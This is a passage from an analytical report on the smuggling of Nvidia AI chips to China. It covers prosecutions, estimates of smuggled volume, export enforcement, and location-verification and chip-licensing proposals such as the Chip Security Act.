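Nvidia's sales channels give smugglers several openings. Some customers buy straight from Nvidia, but many buy from a company that builds the chips into servers, or from a distributor or reseller further along. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a few large distributors that sell to a scattered network of small resellers around the world. Foundries also make most of the chips outside the United States, so American officials have fewer chances to notice or stop a shipment, as the Georgetown University researcher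 Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

### From the first buyer to the final user

Court papers and official statements describe much the same route each time. An intermediary orders servers and names a permitted end user in the paperwork. The goods go to a third country, often Malaysia or Singapore, where until November 2026 exports did not need a licence because of the destination alone. Someone there sends them on to China, where a broker delivers them to the company or institution they were intended for from the start.

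The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes two kinds of intermediaries in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Shell companies buy fairly small lots of chips from resellers. Genuine cloud companies in third countries buy many more from server builders or chipmakers and re-export some of them. The cloud companies are harder to catch because they have a plausible reason to buy thousands of chips.

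Once controlled chips reach China, they can be sold quite openly because China does not outlaw their sale. CNAS researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. In December 2024, the listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, although the researchers thought the sellers' figures were probably unreliable.

### Three criminal cases

In 2025 federal investigators in Texas broke up a ring that had allegedly removed Nvidia's labels from shipments of chips to China and replaced them with the name of a fake company, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. Some of the chips had already reached China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists 1,776 H100s for Hao Global, the company in the Texas case, in a table of known diversions, and cites a plea deal as evidence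 that they arrived.

The largest prosecution concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds them with Nvidia chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to break export law, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. Super Micro is not a defendant. The indictment does not name the manufacturer, but The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reported that it is widely believed to be Super Micro.

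Prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that brokers sent most of them on to China in unmarked boxes. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, the indictment gives a firm figure for only part of this trade, at least $510 million of servers between late April and mid-May 2025.

A Commerce Department officer inspected the buyer's supposed stock in December 2025, after the real servers were gone. Sun and another broker had allegedly filled the warehouse with thousands of dummy servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, and surveillance cameras recorded them at work. During the inspection, one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Smugglers had used false serial numbers before. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, told a House committee in 2025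 that journalists had found smugglers copying serial numbers onto other servers when they heard an inspection was coming.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, and a judge is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027, according to UA.News' *In the US, Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. Liaw denies the charges. His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). Chang remains a fugitive. Super Micro said in August that an independent review had found its current senior managers did not know about the alleged scheme.

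In the third case, Greg Lui was arrested on 1 October 2026. He owns EarthMade Computer, a small technology company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 he bought more than $300 million of restricted servers, gave false documents naming permitted users, and sent the servers through Malaysia and Singapore to China. They charged him with conspiracy to violate export law, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money. The charges, which remain unproven, carry up to 20 years in prison for each conspiracy charge and up to ten for smuggling.

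Much of the evidence comes from payments and correspondence. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. In one transaction, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and sent them to Kuala Lumpur from Los Angeles. A Malaysian official later heard from a co-conspirator that a Chinese buyer had received them. Gameblog's *Un PDG californien de la tech arrêté, risque jusqu'à 20 ans* dates that exchange to about March 2024. If that date is right, a Malaysian official had been told where the servers went about two and a half years before the American arrest.

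Court papers contain less information about the chips' end users. An FBI official alleged in the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) that Lui had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to the Chinese government. A smuggler known as William, by contrast, told reporters about a $120 million order for a Chinese electrical appliance maker.

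The American nonprofit C4ADS searched Chinese procurement records and found universities and research institutes buying restricted chips through small regional suppliers. Some of the buyers reportedly had ties to China's defence and intelligence sectors. C4ADS traced 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, to this route between July 2025 and January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. This is far less than in the Super Micro case, but a specialised military system may not need many chips. Prosecutors did not name a terrorist group or criminal gang as the final user in any of these cases, so the evidence on smuggling mainly concerns misuse by states.

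### Megaspeed

In the best-known case, American authorities suspect that Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, sent chips to China, which would have broken export law. The case has produced no charges so far. Megaspeed also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, which US rules generally allowed before November 2026.

The published evidence on Megaspeed is a gap between the number of chips it imported and the number found at its sites. Bloomberg reported that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia listed the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 seem to be mostly Blackwell chips, which the United States does not let China buy. The gap does not show where the missing chips are,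 and Epoch AI considers it possible that anywhere from none to all 50,000 reached China. Megaspeed says it complies with export law and will cooperate with the American authorities, according to the news site Infobae.

The American government gave its own account in the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (November 2026). Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the lead in a criminal investigation.

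Singapore is investigating whether Megaspeed made false declarations when it bought servers, and whether servers it shipped to Malaysia were then sent elsewhere. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the chips never entered Singapore. The authorities did not find enough evidence to charge Alice Huang, so they let her go but barred her from returning.

Accounts differ on what Commerce did after June 2025. The New York Times reported that the case passed to the Justice Department after a senior Nvidia executive contacted Commerce officials. Notizie.it's *Megaspeed sotto indagine USA* reported that Commerce's inquiry stopped abruptly in late 2025 after an email from Nvidia's top lawyer. The two departments describe the transfer as the next step after the inspection and give no date for it. They said they published the timeline partly to correct inaccurate reports.

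Senior Democrats on two House committees were not satisfied and gave Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick until 1 December to hand over records showing whether Nvidia had contacted investigators and whether anyone had halted the inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Nobody has yet shown that Nvidia's contact caused a halt, and a transfer to criminal prosecutors would normally mean the case had become more serious. But the departments' timeline does not account for the seventeen months between the inspection and their statement.

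Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports about his relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him, and returned later that month. Nvidia's leadership matters for enforcement because investigators need the company's sales records and it cut off Megaspeed on its own authority. Prosecutors have sent Nvidia subpoenas about both Megaspeed and the Super Micro servers but regard it as a witness, not a target, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help in chip smuggling*. In prepared remarks for lawmakers on 1 December, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them.

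### Where the figure of 450,000 chips comes from

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. She does not name its author, but it matches Epoch AI's median of 466,000 chips for those two years. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the smuggled total at 452,000 H100 equivalents, which measure computing power rather than the number of chips. Many smuggled chips are more powerful than an H100, so Epoch AI's 466,000 chips amount to about 660,000 H100 equivalents, roughly a third of China's total AI computing power at the end of 2025.

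Epoch AI based its estimate on counts of chips diverted from the lawful supply chain and of chips resold in China. Every smuggled chip has to be both diverted and resold, so the two counts should roughly agree.

To estimate diversion, Epoch AI added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 157,000 chips. It reduced this total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some chips may never have arrived. It then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Its middle assumption is that about 25% of diverted computing power comes to light, so it multiplied the reduced total by four. No one has measured this rate for chips, so Epoch AI relied on research on tax evasion, where about 25% of cases come to light, and corporate fraud, where about 33% do.

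To estimate how many chips were resold, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell. Reporters' findings suggested there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each selling from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI then allowed for chips that bypass the dealers, which it thought were probably a minority.

The diversion method gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100 equivalents, and the resale method gave 700,000. Epoch AI ran thousands of simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs and combined the results, giving more weight to the diversion method. It is 90% confident that the true total is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

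The table compares its chip counts with earlier ones. Bracketed ranges are 90% intervals. Epoch AI calculated the earlier two-year total by adding the CNAS and ChinaTalk figures.

| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
| Both years | 378,000 (191,000 to 1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000 to 1,086,000) |

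The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took much of its resale method from CNAS. All of them also draw on the same few newspaper investigations.

Trade statistics provide a separate check on the number of smuggled chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two cases in Epoch AI's table imply a price of about $25,000 a chip. At that price, the $3.2 billion difference would buy nearly 130,000 chips. Some of the servers may have contained no AI chips, and the two customs services may classify goods differently. Still, the gap makes a total in the low tens of thousands hard to believe.

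### Why detected and actual diversion differ

In October 2026 Nvidia told MIT Technology Review that the authorities and the press had found only an insignificant amount of diversion, a tiny fraction of the computing power China already had. That description is reasonable if the Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations, which make up about 83% of the chips in Epoch AI's table, don't count as found cases. The remaining known cases come to some 27,000 chips, or around 2% to 3% of the computing power that China bought legally or made itself. Including the allegations raises that share to about a quarter.

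Sun's guilty plea makes the larger figure harder to dismiss, but it does not establish how many servers reached China. The evidence for the Megaspeed allegation is still much weaker.

Even a complete list of known cases would leave out smugglers who have not been caught. Epoch AI's table, published in April 2026, does not include Lui's alleged sales from 2023 and 2024. At $25,000 a chip, $300 million would buy about 12,000 chips, which would make this the third-largest diversion in the table. Investigations also take a long time to become public. BIS put a hold on shipments to the Southeast Asian buyer in the Super Micro case well before prosecutors announced the charges.

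Epoch AI expects officials to uncover a larger share of chip smuggling than of some other illegal trades, because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier deals. Those discoveries help officials count smuggled chips but come too late to keep them from the buyers.

The estimates are so wide mainly because no one knows what share of smuggling is detected. The true total is only a quarter larger than the known one if 80% is detected, but ten times as large if 10% is. Epoch AI says the evidence is not enough to determine which rate is closer, so 450,000 is best read as the middle of a wide range. Nvidia's statement, even if accurate, is weak evidence about the total.

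### Money, penalties and informants

BIS finds diversion through trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' reports of their own violations, and inspections abroad. Reuters reported in 2025 that US authorities have also hidden location trackers in suspicious shipments.

BIS has to do all this on a small budget, which was $191 million in 2025. CNAS calculated that the bureau's enforcement spending had fallen in real terms even as its duties grew. Its annual enforcement budget was $55 million, while smugglers probably made about $140 million from just three reported cases. The Trump administration asked Congress for $313 million for BIS for 2026 and $450 million for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even the larger sum would still leave BIS short, partly because it relies on outdated technology. They want exporters and independent auditors to do more of the checking,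 since inspections take a lot of staff time.

People who are caught face heavy penalties. The joint statement on Megaspeed says 17 defendants have been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. It also claims that export-control fines have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration, but doesn't give the amounts. Much of that rise probably comes from the $252 million fine on Applied Materials, which was unrelated to AI chip smuggling.

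Chipmakers face less risk. Nvidia and the server builders are responsible for what a reseller does with their products only if they know, or avoid finding out, that it intends to divert them. BIS can fine foreign resellers without going to court, but the Justice Department has to indict them and get them extradited to put them in prison. The ChinaTalk podcast episode *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* argued that export controls need a "BNP Paribas moment", a reference to the French bank that paid the United States almost $9 billion in 2014 for breaking sanctions. A penalty of that size would give companies a strong reason to vet their customers more carefully.

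CNAS also recommends paying informants. In April 2025 senators from both parties introduced a bill to reward people who report export violations. CNAS suggests following the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, which gives whistle-blowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. CNAS estimates that their tips have helped the SEC collect $7 billion to $22 billion since 2011. Rewards suit chip smuggling because sales staff, brokers and warehouse workers who see a false order often know more than an inspector can learn in one visit. CNAS also proposes letting private citizens sue violators and keep part of the penalty.

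### Help from transit states

American investigators need help from the countries the chips pass through, but those countries have no duty to enforce American export law. Wong said that Singapore does not enforce it, but does not want companies to use the country to get around it. Singapore can still enforce its own laws, and in early 2025 it charged three men with fraud in a case involving $390 million of servers, which the press linked to Nvidia chips. Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026 over illegal exports of Nvidia's B300 chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

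In November 2026 BIS extended its licence requirement for AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, citing an "unacceptable risk of diversion". It can now examine buyers in those countries before the chips leave, so it relies less on help from the local police afterwards. However, BIS has many more applications to review, and smugglers can look for other routes. C4ADS also found chips moving through India, which is not one of the five countries.

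## Checking where chips are after they are sold

An export licence lets BIS examine a buyer before the chips leave, but a year later BIS may not know where they are. Location verification is any method of establishing where a chip is after its sale. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise and two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), assesses the options. Feldgoise told Tavenner that these checks give investigators leads by flagging chips that are not where they should be, and force smugglers to spend money on evasion. The extra cost should deter some smuggling, but he thinks nobody can know how much.

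### Declarations, visits and cameras

The cheapest way to check where chips are is to ask their owner. A company can swear that its chips are where the licence says they are, and BIS or an auditor can compare the statement with invoices, shipping records and warehouse logs. Avellar and Grunewald suggest tracing a random sample of chips through these records, using language models to do much of the reading. They still rate the method's effectiveness as low, because smugglers can forge documents and hide behind obscure company structures. Even a false sworn statement has some value, because prosecutors can charge the company with lying.

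An inspector who visits a data centre can compare the serial numbers on the chips with a list of what should be there, but BIS often lacks a good list. Its licence and export records show what a company has received over time, not what it holds now, and its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. But data centres that BIS has approved in advance under its "validated end user" scheme must keep them and report twice a year.

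Inspectors also have to tell real chips from fakes. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case allegedly carried the right labels, so Avellar and Grunewald would have inspectors test whether the equipment works and check the labels for signs of tampering. A better but slower test is to switch a chip on and verify its identity using its built-in cryptographic key.

Auditors can inspect a site by video instead of travelling to it. Staff can carry a camera through the building while the auditor directs them, or the auditor can rely on fixed cameras. Staff could fake the inspection with software that generates convincing video in real time, so the auditor might ask them to do something unscripted, such as hold up a code. Avellar and Grunewald rate video as moderately effective.

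They also propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate for inspection. An owner who had smuggled the chips to another country would struggle to get them back in time. The burden on honest owners looks small, since one American computing centre with 1,056 controlled chips already replaced about 0.45% of them each year because of faults. But the embassies would need secure storage and trained staff.

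Avellar and Grunewald rate these return requests as highly effective, but the CSET researchers found mail-in inspections not secure enough. Avellar and Grunewald themselves mention that an owner could move the identifier from a missing chip to another one. The higher rating is reasonable only if embassy staff can detect the swap.

All these inspections start from declared sites and chips. Avellar and Grunewald write that the International Atomic Energy Agency once relied heavily on routine inspections of individual facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency later began to consider a wider range of information about each country. Similarly, inspectors at a declared data centre can discover that chips are missing, but someone else has to find out where they went.

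### How many chips an inspector has to check

Inspectors do not need to examine every chip. Suppose smugglers have diverted a share *f* of the chips on a list. A chip picked at random is still in place with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* chips picked at random are all in place with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one missing chip is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5% of the chips are gone, 59 checks give a probability of 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%. The number of checks rises quickly as the diverted share falls:

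| Share of chips diverted | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For a gap as large as Megaspeed's, about 37% of the chips it reportedly imported, seven checks would be enough.

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the list. An inspector needs about 59 checks to detect a 5% loss from a list of 2,000 chips or 200,000, although that loss is 100 chips in the first case and 10,000 in the second. Sampling is therefore good at detecting large-scale smuggling but poor at detecting the diversion of a small number of chips to a military laboratory. If 1,000 chips from a list of a million had gone to such a laboratory, inspectors would need almost 3,000 checks to detect the loss.

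The formula also depends on several assumptions:

- The list is complete, and the inspector picks at random from all of it. Fifty-nine checks in one warehouse reveal little about chips held elsewhere.
- The owner does not learn which chips the inspector has picked in time to bring them back.
- The inspector recognises every missing or fake chip.
- The list is much longer than the number of checks.

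If inspectors recognise only half of the fakes, the chance of success with 59 checks falls from 95% to about 78%. If they recognise none, more checks do not help. A chip may also be missing for an innocent reason, such as a repair, so its absence is a reason to investigate rather than proof of smuggling.

The second assumption matters for the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress that would require checks on exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, pointed out that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 lists "periodic" on-site audits as an option but does not require them to be random or at short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound because a company that knows the audit date can prepare the site.

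### Timing a signal

A chip that is connected to a network can also help to show where it is. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, set out the idea in an early paper. Satellite positioning is much more precise, but the method in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* is harder to fake because it measures how long a signal takes to travel:

1. A reference server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
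2. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and records the time between sending the number and receiving the reply.

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. The signal has to travel both ways, so a chip that replies to a server after *t* milliseconds is within about 100*t* kilometres of it. If a server in Singapore receives a reply after 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most 800 kilometres away. It could be in Singapore, Malaysia or part of Indonesia, but it cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

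An owner can delay a chip's reply, for instance by sending it along a roundabout route, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is near the server. A slow reply proves very little, since a chip that answers in 30 milliseconds may be in Shenzhen, or in Singapore on a poor connection. A regulator therefore has to make owners show that their chips are near an approved place, and investigate when a reply is slow or missing. Indirect cables and the time needed to sign the reply make a chip seem further away than it is, so honest owners need a server fairly close by.

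The secret key ties the reply to one chip. Without it, a reply would show only that some computer near Singapore had answered, and a smuggler could leave a cheap machine there to answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Because the key is inside the chip, the machine would have to forward the random number to Shenzhen and wait for the answer, which would add at least 26 milliseconds. The machine also couldn't store answers in advance, because the server sends a new number each time.

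These checks fail if somebody copies a chip's key. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access to a chip might be able to extract the key. They propose instead identifying each chip by a "fingerprint" of its hardware. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. An adversary who took over a reference server could also falsify the times.

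Avellar and Grunewald add that smugglers could use private fibre and other fast connections to shorten the delay. That would work against a server that estimates distance from the usual speed of internet traffic, but not against one that relies on the physical limit and leaves some margin. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, a reply that arrives within 8 milliseconds cannot come from more than 1,200 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back.

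The CSET researchers say the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to tell Malaysia from China, but may not be enough to tell Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, just across the strait.

A chip cannot reply while it is packed for shipping, so the method gives little information between export and installation. Smugglers who divert chips in transit can also keep them offline permanently. To detect this, BIS would need a register of the chips that should be replying.

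### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already uses the timing method. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described it in December 2025 as an optional program that estimates a chip's position from delays in its communication with servers run by Nvidia. The software also monitors the condition and inventory of a customer's chips. It became generally available in May 2026 and works with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It can also confirm cryptographically that Blackwell and Vera Rubin hardware is genuine.

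On 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang was due to testify at a public Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. These companies, which specialise in cloud computing for AI, will use the tool to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that Nvidia would also check customers' sites after delivery, and that the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips. For comparison, Megaspeed alone reportedly imported at least 136,000 chips.

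Nvidia did not give a start date. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what will happen to a customer that refuses. Nvidia does have some commercial influence over these companies, since they will want its next generation of chips.

The larger weakness is that the customer installs the software. Neoclouds matter because some of the largest alleged diversions involve cloud companies, but a shell company that buys a few hundred chips from a reseller is not a neocloud and has a strong reason not to install the software. On the day of Nvidia's announcement, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said it had shipped the servers with Blackwell chips reportedly found in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. Fleet Intelligence could have helped in that case only if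 the customer had installed it, or if someone had asked why the customer had not.

Accounts differ on what Nvidia can see. TecnoAndroid says the program sends its readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes TechCrunch as reporting that the program does not give data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled chips on its own. Both could be right if Nvidia stores the data without examining it, but then a missing chip might go unnoticed until the next audit.

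Nvidia also created the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to both Huang and the board. A week earlier it had said the officer would report to a board committee. John Busenbark, a management professor at the University of Notre Dame, told Reuters the role was "almost certainly more ceremonial than substantive". The reporting line matters because the officer may have to refuse a large sale that the chief executive wants.

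### Comparing the methods

The CSET researchers compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and several ways of locating a chip electronically. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four standards. The others were not secure enough, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

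They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare what each method would cost with how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing in any scenario. This result does not depend on a single estimate of costs, though it still depends on the range of assumptions in the model. Smugglers would also adapt once a system was running.

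Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods as highly effective. They estimate that firmware (the basic software built into a chip) for signal timing would cost less than $1 million to develop, and that a network of reference servers would cost another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They expect chipmakers, not BIS, to build the system. The cost figures come from an IAPS paper that proposed the method, and Grunewald works at IAPS, so an independent estimate would be useful.

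| Method | Cost | Coverage | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sworn declarations and documents | Lowest | Every company that has to file them | Lies, forged papers and shell companies |
| Site inspections | High for each visit | A sample of chips at sites that inspectors can enter | Advance warning, convincing dummies or an incomplete list |
| Monitoring software | Free to Nvidia's customers | Chips whose operators install it | An operator that leaves it off or tampers with it |
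| Signal timing | Under $1 million for firmware, then $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers | Every connected chip with the right firmware | A copied key, a compromised server or a chip kept offline |

Both teams would combine methods. Signal timing can be used to monitor many chips continuously, and inspectors can then visit the places where replies are slow or missing. A small inspectorate would achieve more this way than by visiting sites at random, but it would still need to make some random visits to catch anyone who had copied a key.

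### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make such checks compulsory. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced it in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version unanimously in March 2026.

That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. Commerce could choose software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including on-site audits. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reported that sworn declarations by companies would also be acceptable. Chipmakers would have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to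 AI chips*.

How much the law achieves will depend on the choice of mechanism. A rule that accepted sworn declarations would add little to what BIS can already demand. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the bill in December 2026 required either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Commerce could therefore comply by choosing inventory software, which the CSET researchers thought was not secure enough.

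By then the bill was close to becoming law. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chips. House and Senate leaders had already approved its inclusion. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded "yeah, of course we can do this" in private technical discussions, although they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to a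 request to confirm this.

Foster sponsors the bill and is the only source for the conversation, but other evidence makes his account plausible. Engineers have tested a rudimentary version of signal timing on Nvidia's H100. In 2025 independent experts told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia has since released a product that does part of the job. It is therefore inaccurate to call it infeasible to find the approximate position of a chip whose owner cooperates, but nobody has yet tested the method on a large scale against smugglers who are trying to defeat it.

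Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, warns that the new chip bills would add cost and uncertainty and drive customers to other suppliers. In 1998 he voted to put communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. The estimated cost of signal timing is tiny compared with the price of the chips. The more serious risk is that buyers will not trust a chip that reports its position to an American company.

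In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, citing claims by unnamed American experts that the company could track and remotely disable its chips (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The regulator also referred to American proposals to track chips, so the bill was affecting Nvidia's business in China well before Congress had voted on it.

### Chips that need a licence to run

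The Chip Security Act would help the government find a smuggled chip but would not let anyone switch it off. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, under which an advanced processor would need a licence to operate and would have to verify that licence before connecting.

Ansari describes a design that could enforce such a rule inside the chip. Small security circuits hold an allowance of computing work, which falls as the chip calculates. To renew it, the chip produces a random number, the licensing authority returns a signed licence, and the circuits check the signature against a key stored permanently in the chip. If nobody renews the licence, the allowance runs out and the circuits block essential functions. The authority can therefore stop a smuggled chip from working by refusing its next licence, without having to find the chip or send it a command.

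Each of these circuits would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100, and an attacker would have to deal with circuits spread across the whole chip. Another design puts a single supervising processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, through which all data to and from the AI chip must pass. This is easier to protect physically, but it creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip down. The cheapest approach would adapt the H100's existing performance counters. Ansari considers it the weakest against an adversary because engineers designed the counters for debugging.

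None of this is ready, and the part that counts the work has no working prototype yet. Ansari cites one estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. A project that began at the end of 2026 would take effect between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Older chips would still lack the new circuits.

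The security objection to a licensing system is that it gives someone the power to stop other people's computers. A thief who obtained the signing key could license smuggled chips, and an attacker who disabled the licensing service could halt legitimate data centres once their allowances ran out. Foreign buyers would also have to trust the US government not to withhold licences during a trade dispute. Nvidia publicly rejects backdoors, kill switches and spyware.

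*The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the campaign group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, replies that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause it quotes says only that the Act may not be read as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation. A company could still build such a mechanism, or a later Congress could require one. The reply does answer the charge that this bill requires kill switches, since signal timing only measures where a chip is.

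Defenders of licensing have some technical answers. An allowance lasting months would keep data centres running through a short failure of the licensing service. Publishing the design of the security circuits would let buyers look for hidden functions, and some proposals recommend open-source components. Ansari argues that the hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can find evidence of tampering.

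These measures would reduce the risk of accidents and theft, but they cannot reassure a government that fears a deliberate refusal, because the system relies on the supplier being able to refuse. The supplier of such a chip would have much the same power over it as a cloud company has over a chip it rents out. Countries that buy chips to avoid that dependence would have good reason to choose other suppliers.

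### Who is using the chip

Even a perfect location check cannot show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a processor in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The processor would take the same time to reply to the reference server in both cases.

A foreign military could rent a chip through a front company and misuse it, even if the chip passed every inspection. Inspections would also miss a criminal group that rented a few chips. Finding either one depends on what the data centre's owner knows about its customers.

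## Renting computing power across borders

Until November 2026, the operator of a data centre outside China who knowingly rented chips to a Chinese company usually had no reason to think this broke American law. Suppose a Malaysian company had lawfully bought 5,000 H100s. A Chinese developer needed a licence to buy those chips anywhere, but it could rent them over the internet, train a model on them and download the weights. Because the chips stayed in Malaysia, on the usual reading of the rules nobody had exported anything to the developer.

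The National Law Review (2026) traces the practice to the October 2023 rule, which restricted chips "for an entity" headquartered in China but did not expressly mention computing sold as a service. Unlike smuggling, renting also appeared to be legal. Data centres went up in neighbouring countries to meet the demand, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips.

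Import figures only roughly indicate how much computing power Chinese companies rented, because some of the chips served other customers and some went on to China. One provider, Megaspeed, had the equivalent of about 86,000 chips at its sites, although Chinese companies did not necessarily rent all of them.

### The new data-centre licence

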